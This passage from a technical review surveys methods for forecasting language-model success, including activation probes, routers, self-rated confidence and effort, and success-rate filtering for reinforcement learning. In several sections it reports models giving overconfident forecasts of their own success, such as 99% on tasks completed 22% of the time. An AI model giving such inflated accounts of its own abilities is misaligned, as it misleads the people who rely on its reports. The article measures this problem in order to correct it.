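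Human difficulty is a poor substitute for the model's own success rate. At every level of effort, probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's success predicted its failures better than the students' results did. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) estimated problem difficulty by fitting a Rasch model to the answers of 32 language models. These estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with MATH's five levels and 0.55 with the ratings of programming problems on the contest website Codeforces.

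*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, reported a similar contrast using probes trained on 60 models. The best correlation was 0.88 for human difficulty on AMC problems and 0.58 for GSM8K difficulty based on other language models' results. These figures come from different questions, so the contrast could be due to the questions rather than the source of the labels. The 2026 paper rules out that explanation by using the same AMC problems for both types of label.

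Word frequencies come closer to matching the probes' performance on programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, they had AUROCs of at least 0.83 for three models whose probes scored between 0.81 and 0.91. They slightly beat the probe for one of these models, a small version of DeepSeek R1. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from several websites, so a problem's wording may reveal its source and therefore roughly how hard it is. Prompt length scored only about 0.6 for these models, so a comparison with length alone would have made the probes look much better.

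### Whether longer reasoning hides the signal

When GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from activations at the end of the prompt. That is plausible, because a model that reasons for longer does more of its work after the probe has made its forecast. The results for separate test sets are less consistent:

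| Test set | Problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

Most of the drop in the average comes from AIME. At high effort the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC on AIME depends entirely on how the probe ranked the two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The decline on AMC is much better evidence, since that test set has hundreds of failures. The AUROC on MATH did not decline.

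Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network that can combine activations in more complex ways. Its average AUROC at high effort was 0.76, which they take as a sign that the activations still contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. But the improvement comes from the same two AIME failures, where the nonlinear probe scored 0.858. It did worse than the linear probe on MATH (0.823) and GSM8K (0.610). It was also much worse at predicting success rates on AMC, with a correlation of 0.11 compared with the linear probe's 0.40.

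Some indirect evidence suggests that reasoning models differ from others mainly once they start writing. Gjølbye and colleagues tracked models' activations from token to token as they wrote solutions, and measured the directness of each path as the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the path's length. Longer answers have less direct paths, so they adjusted for answer length. After this adjustment, reasoning models' paths were more direct on harder programming problems (median correlation 0.41), while similar models without reasoning training showed almost no relationship (−0.04). Probes on activations at the end of the prompt showed no matching difference between the two kinds of model. However, these probes predicted a problem's average difficulty for 32 models rather than whether a particular model would succeed.

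### Changing the difficulty signal

A successful probe shows that activations are correlated with success or difficulty, but the model may not use that information. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to its activations as it wrote. When they pushed the activations towards "easy", the model solved more of a set of 500 MATH problems, wrote shorter answers and used more Python code. Pushing towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy and made answers longer. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached its length limit, while the steered model solved the problem. The gain may come from breaking a small model out of such loops, rather than from changing its estimate of difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison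 with a random direction of the same size, which would help distinguish these explanations.

Lugoloobi and Russell also trained the same model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers, and fitted new probes after each training step. The model's accuracy on the 500 problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes for human difficulty stayed about as good or improved, but those for difficulty based on other models' results got up to 50% worse in the early and middle layers. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that difficulty labels based on models' results go out of date as models improve. This warning is reasonable, although it comes from one training run. The decline doesn't show that the activations lost information about the model's own success, because the labels described other models.

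In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that produce the difficulty signal. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. The researchers trained a probe to predict human difficulty ratings of maths problems. They then switched off all but one head in the last layer and measured how the remaining head's output changed the probe's prediction for easy and hard problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, four heads responded more to easy problems and four others more to hard ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear pattern.

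Weakening the "easy" heads and strengthening the "hard" ones raised the predicted difficulty of the easiest problems from 2.7 to 3.8 on the rating scale. This test is partly circular because the researchers had used the same probe to choose the heads, so they repeated it with a second probe trained on separate data. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reverse change, which should make problems look easier, lowered predicted difficulty by 0.135, while the same change to randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.370. The chosen heads had a larger effect than random ones in Llama and in a version of DeepSeek R1, so the evidence for special difficulty heads is weakest in Qwen2.5-7B, even though that model showed the clearest pattern.

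### Information about the model or about the question

A probe might predict success because the activations contain information specific to the answering model, such as whether it has memorised a fact. Or the activations might just represent the question better than an ordinary embedding does, in which case the probe learns about the model only from the success labels. The comparison by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because their text-only classifier used an embedding network rather than a second language model. A better control is to predict one model's success from another model's activations.

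Varshney, Surla and colleagues at NVIDIA made this comparison in *LLM Router* (2026), using exam questions, programming problems and Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows AUROCs for the six models whose own activations they could use, along with those of the text-only classifier that did best on average. The text-only figures come from a separate set of test questions, so small differences from the other columns mean little.

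| Answering model | Its own activations | Best other model's activations | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.826 | 0.886 | 0.807 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.804 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.750 | 0.883 | 0.799 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.839 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.886 | 0.883 | 0.826 |

For five of the six models, another model's activations predicted success at least slightly better than the model's own. The exception was Qwen3.5 122B, whose activations were also the best predictor for every other model in the table. The two GPT-OSS models are an especially useful comparison because their activations are about equally informative overall. The smaller model's activations predicted the larger model's success with an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.804 for the larger model's own. The larger model's activations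 predicted the smaller model's success with an AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.826 for the smaller model's own. If a model's activations carried much information about its success that other models' activations lack, each model's own activations should have predicted better.

Varshney and colleagues then built a predictor called SharedTrunkNet. It takes a compressed version of the activations from one or more open models and uses a single neural network to estimate every available model's chance of success. Training one network for all the models lets it learn from questions that are hard for many of them. The table compares its average AUROC with that of the best text-only classifier in three groups of models.

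| Group | Models | Text-only classifier | SharedTrunkNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 0.804 | 0.856 |
| Small models | 20 | 0.762 | 0.826 |
| Mixed sizes, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.882 |

The method works for closed models such as GPT-5.4, whose activations Varshney and colleagues could not access, but the activations it uses instead have to come from a suitable model. Simple probes on Nemotron Nano's activations averaged 0.748 for the mixed group, well below the text-only classifier.

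Other results also suggest that probes mostly use information about the question. Torti and colleagues improved nearest-neighbour routing by using the hidden states of a model that the router could not choose. Lugoloobi and Russell found that a model with half a billion parameters represented human difficulty almost as well as one with 72 billion (correlations of 0.82 and 0.88), although the two must differ greatly in what they can solve. Much of that signal may be fairly simple. The human-difficulty probe that Lee and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings, but only 0.10 after they adjusted for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first token. For their other two models, the adjusted correlations were 0.29 and 0.43.

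These results don't rule out that activations contain information specific to the model. A model's own activations could be better predictors on obscure facts, where success depends on what that model happened to memorise, and averages over whole benchmarks could hide this. A more direct test would take the questions that only one of two models answers correctly and check whether each model's own activations predict its successes better than the other model's activations do.

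### Training the model to produce a forecast

An ordinary probe uses activations that the model learned to produce for writing text. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to produce activations for forecasting whether it will succeed. It adds a special token to the end of the prompt, then trains a small classifier on that token's activations and small adjustments to the model's weights that apply only to the token. The model discards the token before it starts writing, so its answers stay the same.

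The table gives AUROCs for this method and an ordinary last-token classifier, both on Qwen3-8B, and for DeBERTa, a fine-tuned text encoder with 435 million parameters.

| Prompts | DeBERTa | Last-token classifier | IntroLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K) | 0.758 | 0.871 | 0.891 |
| HotpotQA, questions about long passages | 0.718 | 0.810 | 0.863 |
| Chat messages | 0.863 | not reported | 0.901 |

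Most of the improvement over DeBERTa comes from using Qwen3-8B's activations. On general questions, the special token adds only 2 of the 13 points. It helps more on HotpotQA, where the prompts average about 1,500 tokens. DeBERTa is at a disadvantage there because it can process only 512 tokens. The general questions also mix three benchmarks of different difficulty, which can raise any classifier's AUROC.

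### Choosing models and deciding how many answers to sample

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to route MATH problems among five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. With each option, they generated five answers per problem and took a majority vote. The costs cover the whole test set and include running the probes.

| Choice | Accuracy | Cost |
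|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probe router, balancing accuracy and cost | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, ignoring cost | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Oracle router | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The paper's headline result is that the balanced router cost about 70% less than GPT-OSS-20B at high effort. Compared with always using medium effort, the router was 0.7 points more accurate and cost 7% more, so most of the saving was available without a probe. The router that ignored cost is more impressive, because it beat any individual model and cost a third less than high effort. On GSM8K, routing was barely more accurate than always using the cheap maths model, and cost slightly more.

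SharedTrunkNet's routing results also depend on the models available. Among the 11 large models, Varshney and colleagues used it to raise accuracy 10.9 points above the best single model, closing 46% of the gap to the oracle, while the best text-only router gained 8.3 points. In the mixed group, SharedTrunkNet had a larger advantage in AUROC, but it raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 1.1 for the text-only router. All nine models in that group were right on 52% of the questions and all were wrong on another 13%, so the choice of model made no difference on about 65% of the questions.

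A probe's output can also determine how many answers to sample from one model before taking a majority vote. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate the easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels from the hardest. If the probe rates a problem as easier than average for the dataset, the model answers once. Otherwise the model keeps answering until enough of its recent answers agree.

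On 500 MATH problems, the probe method reduced the number of answers that Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, gave per problem from 40 to 5.2. Accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 67.6% for voting over 40 answers. An existing method that samples until the answers agree, without a probe, needed 10.6 answers, so adding the probe roughly halved the number. On the 30 much harder AIME problems from 2024, the probe method used 18.8 answers per problem, although Gemma solved only three or four of them.

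The AIME result shows a weakness of using difficulty for this purpose. Extra votes help most when the right answer is only slightly more common than the most common wrong answer. If the model almost always gives the same wrong answer, more votes won't change the result. Yoon and colleagues trained their probe on human difficulty levels, which don't distinguish these cases. Their threshold also depends on the dataset's average, which a system handling a stream of unrelated requests would have to estimate.

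### New datasets and closed models

Probes are more robust than text-only classifiers on unfamiliar facts, but they can still fail badly on new material. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on one set of maths problems and tested them on another, with these AUROCs:

| Model | Trained and tested on MATH | Trained on GSM8K, tested on MATH | Trained and tested on GSM8K | Trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K |
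|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.762 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek R1, 7B version | 0.739 | 0.589 | 0.640 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.845 | 0.662 | 0.761 | 0.710 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.850 | 0.540 | 0.629 | 0.725 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.860 | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.692 |

The probes for the two ordinary Qwen models lost about 0.05 when tested on the dataset they weren't trained on. Those for the reasoning models lost between 0.15 and 0.31 when trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, even though both datasets contain maths problems in English. For GPT-OSS-20B, training on the harder and more varied MATH problems worked better, and at medium and high effort those probes did at least as well on GSM8K as probes trained on GSM8K.

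SharedTrunkNet shows a similar pattern. When Varshney and colleagues trained it on science and technology questions, its routing accuracy on humanities and social science questions from the same benchmark was only 0.7 points lower than with the full training set. When they removed Humanity's Last Exam from the training data and tested on it, routing accuracy fell from 44.3% to 32.9%. The average AUROC was 0.637, which is poor but better than the best text-only classifier's 0.554. Wang and colleagues, who used this design in their own router, also found that its difficulty estimates became much worse on unfamiliar categories.

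Every probe needs access to some model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their closed models. A router can get around this by running an open model on the prompt and using its activations to predict whether the closed model will succeed. In Varshney and colleagues' group of large models, running the open model added only 0.8% to what they paid for answers. The predictor still needs thousands of graded answers from each closed model.

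## Asking the model whether it will succeed

The simplest way to predict whether a model will succeed is to ask it, which is possible even with closed models whose activations outsiders can't read. The answers usually rank tasks somewhat better than chance, but the stated probabilities tend to be too high. In one experiment, a model's forecasts averaged 99% on tasks it completed 22% of the time. Newer models are not reliably better at either ranking or calibration.

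### Judging a question and judging an answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) distinguishes two kinds of forecast. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. For the question "Who was the third US president?", a model might give a P(IK) of 0.7, a P(True) of 0.9 for the answer "Thomas Jefferson" and a P(True) of 0.1 for "James Monroe". A cascade can use P(True), but a router has to choose a model before there is an answer, so it needs P(IK).

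To get P(True), the researchers showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "true". For P(IK), they fine-tuned the whole model, with an added output that gives the forecast after the last token of the question. To make the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which trains the model to forecast its success rate of two thirds.

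The table shows AUROCs for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. The second version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version trained on GSM8K.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
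| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia version ranked new kinds of question better than chance, but its probabilities were often badly wrong, and mostly too low. Its squared error on story completion was 0.431, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

The forecasts depended on more than the question's topic. The model's forecast was an 18% chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, and this rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Correct hints for maths problems raised P(IK) more than wrong ones did.

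Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects the model's own knowledge or just the general difficulty of a question. They trained two models of equal size on different text and compared them on trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on the others. P(IK) therefore reflected each model's own knowledge, but only slightly.

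Even that small difference could come from the labels, since each model had trained on its own results. So the researchers also trained each model to predict the other's success. Model B predicted its own results better than model A predicted them (AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.846), but both predicted A's results equally well (0.863). As with probes, most of the useful information seems to be about the question.

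### Sorting questions from easiest to hardest

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models to rank questions instead of giving probabilities. They divided 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, into 250 groups of four. Each model ranked the questions in each group from easiest to hardest for itself, then answered them in separate sessions.

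In the true order, questions that the model got right come before those it got wrong, and within each set, questions with shorter answers come before those with longer ones. The score is the share of pairs that the model put in the right order. Suppose the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model predicts 1, 4, 2, 3. It wrongly puts question 4 before 2 and 3, so it gets four of the six pairs right and scores 67%.

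Large models scored around 70% and small ones around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3%, and four comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can predict its mistakes. The reasoning models answered 88.2% of the questions correctly, so if their errors were spread at random, only about 21% of pairs would contain one right and one wrong answer. Answer length would decide the other 79%. A model that couldn't predict its mistakes at all could still score 68% by ordering lengths correctly in 73% of those pairs and guessing on the rest. Scoring only the mixed pairs would test the ability needed for routing.

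### Effort, ability and confidence

It may be better to ask a model about something other than its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate six things from 1 to 10: the effort a task took, their understanding of it, their ability to do it, its pleasantness, its relevance to their goals and their self-esteem. The 38 tasks ranged from chess puzzles to moral questions. In the main experiments, models gave the ratings after answering, so the ratings are not forecasts.

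For most models, ratings of effort or ability predicted success better than ratings of confidence. The best rating for each model beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average, but choosing the best one after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage. Averaged over 17 overlapping task categories, effort scored 0.682 and confidence 0.664. Effort did better on reasoning, but on factual knowledge it scored 0.683, compared with 0.825 for confidence and 0.856 for ability. Ties are one reason confidence did worse overall, because 37% of its ratings were 10 out of 10.

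The researchers also tested how much each rating adds to two simple predictors, the length of the prompt and Claude Opus 4.7's rating of how hard each question would be for a language model. Claude Opus 4.7 was not one of the 12 models. They measured the improvement in pseudo-R², the fraction by which a predictor lowers the average penalty −ln(p) compared with giving every question the same forecast. If a model is right half the time, a gain of 0.1 lowers the average penalty from 0.69 to about 0.62. The table shows the gains on the easier set of tasks, averaged over the 12 models.

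| Self-rating | Gain over prompt length | Gain over Opus 4.7's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.097 | 0.008 |
| Ability | 0.065 | 0.008 |
| Confidence | 0.061 | 0.010 |
| Understanding | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Pleasantness | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Goal relevance | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Self-esteem | 0.014 | 0.005 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasise that effort, ability and confidence still add something for most models after accounting for the outside rating. This is true statistically, but the gains are tiny, and effort loses its advantage over confidence. A model's report of its own effort seems to be mostly a difficulty rating that another strong model could supply. However, larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, which would be expected if the ratings partly reflect the model's own ability.

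In a separate test, models reflected before answering and could decline a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28.2% of a hard set correctly when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer. That figure rose to 35.2% when it first considered its confidence and to 39.4% when it considered the effort required. The same instructions changed the results of GPT-5.2 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by about one percentage point or less.

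### Forecasts for coding and agent tasks

Advance forecasts matter more when an attempt takes many steps and is expensive. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three open models to estimate, from the task description alone, their chances of completing command-line tasks such as configuring a server. Each model then attempted every task 32 times. In the table, overconfidence is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

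| Model | Success, easier tasks | Overconfidence | Success, harder tasks | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder tasks by nearly as much as their success rates fell, but the forecasts were much too high on both the easier and the harder tasks.

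GLM-5.2, the large model, was the best calibrated, with a squared error of 0.21 on the easier tasks. But always predicting 73%, the model's average success rate, would have given an error of at most 0.20. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never did.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes to several files of a real program. Before any attempt, a forecasting agent could read the program but not run or change it. It used the same model as the agent that would do the work. The AUROCs were 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts averaged 99%. These figures are imprecise because there were so few tasks, and the 95% interval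 for Claude runs from 0.49 to 0.78. The AUROCs were slightly lower for all three models when the forecaster saw the finished work.

Overconfidence seems to shrink as models improve for some developers' models but not others. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) collected advance forecasts from Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank the tasks better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. The researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could solve the whole task before giving its forecast. On longer programming tasks, which a model can't solve before forecasting, reasoning models' forecasts were no better than those of other models. None of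 these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

An agent's success is hard to predict partly because it depends on choices the agent hasn't yet made. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of long web searches and expert-level questions. Stated confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of no more than 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. On one benchmark, 87% of the searches contained at least one explicit change of direction, such as dropping one clue to follow another, and the average was 8.5 changes per search. Confidence in an approach that the agent later abandons is weak evidence about the final answer. A forecast from the question alone is unlikely to do much better than one made halfway through.

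### Why models misjudge their chances

A model can rank tasks by difficulty using only information about which ones are harder for it than others. To give calibrated probabilities of success, it also needs information about how often it succeeds overall.

A model's training text is a poor guide to whether the model will succeed on a question. It contains a lot about what people find hard, such as which subjects belong in a graduate course, and some reports of what older models got wrong. It can't contain the new model's own results, because people wrote it before the model existed. A model that relies on this text will rank questions by how hard they are for people, which differs from how hard they are for models. The model may also miss what makes a question hard. If it overlooks the need to bring the car to the car wash, it has no reason to doubt its answer. In the economics-exam experiment,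 models rated questions with a harmful irrelevant passage as slightly easier.

Training text doesn't explain overconfidence so easily, because reports about weaker, older models should make a new model too pessimistic. One possible explanation is that, on long tasks, the model bases its forecast on how manageable each step looks and ignores how the risk of a mistake adds up across steps.

Later training can also distort a model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness left models badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but flattening all the probabilities by the same fixed amount largely corrected this. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's judgements of finished work and cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Anyone with enough graded results from similar tasks can correct a model's overconfidence by rescaling,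 but this doesn't change how the model's estimates rank against each other.

### Learning from failure

A model that sees its own results could learn to correct its forecasts. To test this, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it saw the result. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per offer, while one that accepted every contract would earn nothing.

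By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts and still earned almost nothing. Several other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, but every model's average forecast stayed above 50%.

The profits rose mostly because the models accepted fewer contracts, while their ranking of the contracts improved little. Overconfidence had kept them from using the ranking ability they already had. Suppose a model accepts only the half of the contracts that it rates most promising and completes 65% of them. It earns $0.30 per accepted contract, or $0.15 per offer. If it ranked the contracts the same way but forecast a more than 50% chance of success on every one, it would accept them all and earn nothing.

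A longer record can help more. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stored models' past tasks, along with the confidence the models had stated and their results. After a model answers a new question, the system finds 50 similar tasks on which the model had stated similar confidence, and calculates how often the model was right. The model also reads the retrieved cases and revises its confidence. The final estimate is the average of that success rate and the revised confidence. This improved calibration on reasoning, coding and agent tasks. Using another model's record usually worked almost as well, except where the two models made different mistakes. Because the estimate is made after the model has answered, the experiment doesn't show how much a record would improve forecasts made beforehand.

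Training can build the experience into the model. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on household tasks in a text-based game. With each action, the model stated the probability c that the whole attempt would succeed, and earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rewards honest probabilities. If the true chance is 20%, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while stating 0.9 earns only 0.35.

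Across four versions of the training, average calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the model learning that success was rare, which lowered its average confidence from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Ranking also improved. At the first step, before any feedback from the game, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The model had learned which tasks it tended to fail, but its first forecasts still did not distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

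### Information that a stated forecast can miss

A model whose stated forecast is poor may still have the information internally. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, for example, predicted success better than the same models' stated confidence did. Putting a forecast into words is a separate skill, and a model may have had little training in it.

In an extreme case, Hathidara's untrained model gave a forecast of exactly 50% at the first step on all 64 tasks in one test when it always took the most probable next word. Its activations may still have distinguished easy tasks from hard ones. The improvement after training doesn't show whether they did, because the success labels could have taught the model which tasks were hard rather than how to report information it already had. Comparing a probe fitted to the untrained model's activations with the trained model's forecasts on the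 same new tasks would help separate the two explanations.

There is some evidence that models' decisions are consistent with their stated forecasts. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues found that models chose roughly as a rational but cautious person would, given the stated probabilities. If the models had better information about their chances, they didn't use it in their forecasts or in choosing contracts.

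## Estimating difficulty from sampled answers

The most direct way to find out whether a model can answer a prompt is to have it try several times. If the answers can be checked, for example with program tests, the share that are correct estimates the success rate. If they can't be checked, disagreement among them is still a useful sign that the model may be wrong. Both methods require generating answers, which a prediction from the prompt would avoid, so the value of the estimate depends on how much compute the extra answers take.

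### Counting correct answers

If a model with success rate p answers a prompt K times, the share of correct answers has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / K ).

When a model's true success rate on a prompt is 0.5, the standard error of the rate estimated from K sampled answers is 0.22 with K = 5 and 0.07 with K = 50. Halving the error takes four times as many answers.

Low success rates are hard to tell from zero. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. The chance that every attempt fails is still 52% with 32 attempts and 8% with 128.

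Repeated attempts can show that a model is able to solve a task it failed at first. In the command-line experiments of Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 42% of its attempts at the easier tasks, but it solved 85% of those tasks at least once in 32 attempts. For the much larger GLM-5.2, the figures were 73% and 92%. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's failures were therefore on tasks it sometimes solved.

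*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured how reproducible difficulty labels based on such counts are. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, agreement between repeated evaluations was about 0.80 with 32 answers per problem and 0.88 with 128.

### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

Developers use these counts to choose training problems. In reinforcement learning on maths or code, a model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more probable. A widely used method called GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which sets how strongly training favours it:

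advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model's success rate on the problem is p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight answers, this is 99% for a success rate of 0.5 but only 15% for 0.02 or 0.98.

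Wasted groups use a lot of training time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which writing the answers took between 70% and more than 90% of each training step's time. In their own tests, it took about half.

Many developers therefore filter the problems before training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) ran a weak and a strong Qwen model 16 times each on every problem and discarded those that the weak model solved at least 15 times. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) kept maths problems with a measured success rate above 0 and at most 0.8, and lowered the upper limit to 0.4 for instruction-following tasks.

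Requiring at least one success removes impossible problems and some with faulty reference answers, but it also removes problems that are very hard but solvable. With 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves 2% of the time has a 72% chance of being discarded. Such problems might have become useful as the model improved during training.

Success rates also go out of date as the model learns. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, compared four ways of choosing problems:

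- Live testing generates answers to each candidate problem with the current model and discards groups in which all the answers get the same reward.
- A fixed filter chooses the problems once, before training.
- A third method uses each problem's results from earlier in training.
- The researchers' own method starts from past results, then checks how uncertain the current model is about each next word of the problem text. It keeps the half of the candidates with the most uncertainty.

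The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after training, with the number of answers generated, in millions, in brackets.

| Model trained | Live testing | Fixed filter | Past results | Past results and current check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4% (7.6) | 46.9% (3.3) | 48.1% (3.3) | 48.8% (3.1) |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B version | 60.9% (2.4) | 50.4% (1.6) | 59.4% (1.6) | 60.1% (1.5) |
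| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.1% (11.4) | 24.5% (5.9) | 33.9% (5.9) | 34.4% (4.8) |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1% (3.0) | 50.7% (1.6) | 54.2% (1.6) | 54.7% (1.5) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.8% (13.1) | 51.6% (6.3) | 58.6% (6.3) | 59.7% (3.9) |

The fixed filter was between 1.5 and 10.5 points less accurate than live testing. Using past results required as many answers as the fixed filter but never lost more than 1.5 points. The fixed filter's main problem therefore seems to be that its choices became outdated. Adding the check on the current model reduced the number of answers somewhat further, with no clear change in accuracy. Its largest lead over live testing, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, came almost entirely from one of the six benchmarks.

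### Dividing attempts among problems

A system that has many problems to solve and a limited budget can also use success rates to decide how many attempts each problem gets. Suppose that it has already assigned k attempts to a problem and can check the results. One more attempt helps only if the first k fail and the next succeeds, so it raises the chance of solving the problem by

p(1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success rate | Gain from the 1st attempt | Gain from the 5th | Gain from the 20th |
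|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.082 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.0001 | about 0 |

The gain from attempt k + 1 is largest when the success rate is 1/(k + 1), so a fifth attempt is most useful on problems that the model solves 20% of the time. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) works out the best way to divide attempts among problems when the success rates are known and the system has to assign all the attempts in advance. Problems of medium difficulty get the most attempts and hopeless ones get none. Escalating to a stronger model also helps most on problems of medium difficulty. With a larger budget, the problems that get the most attempts are harder.

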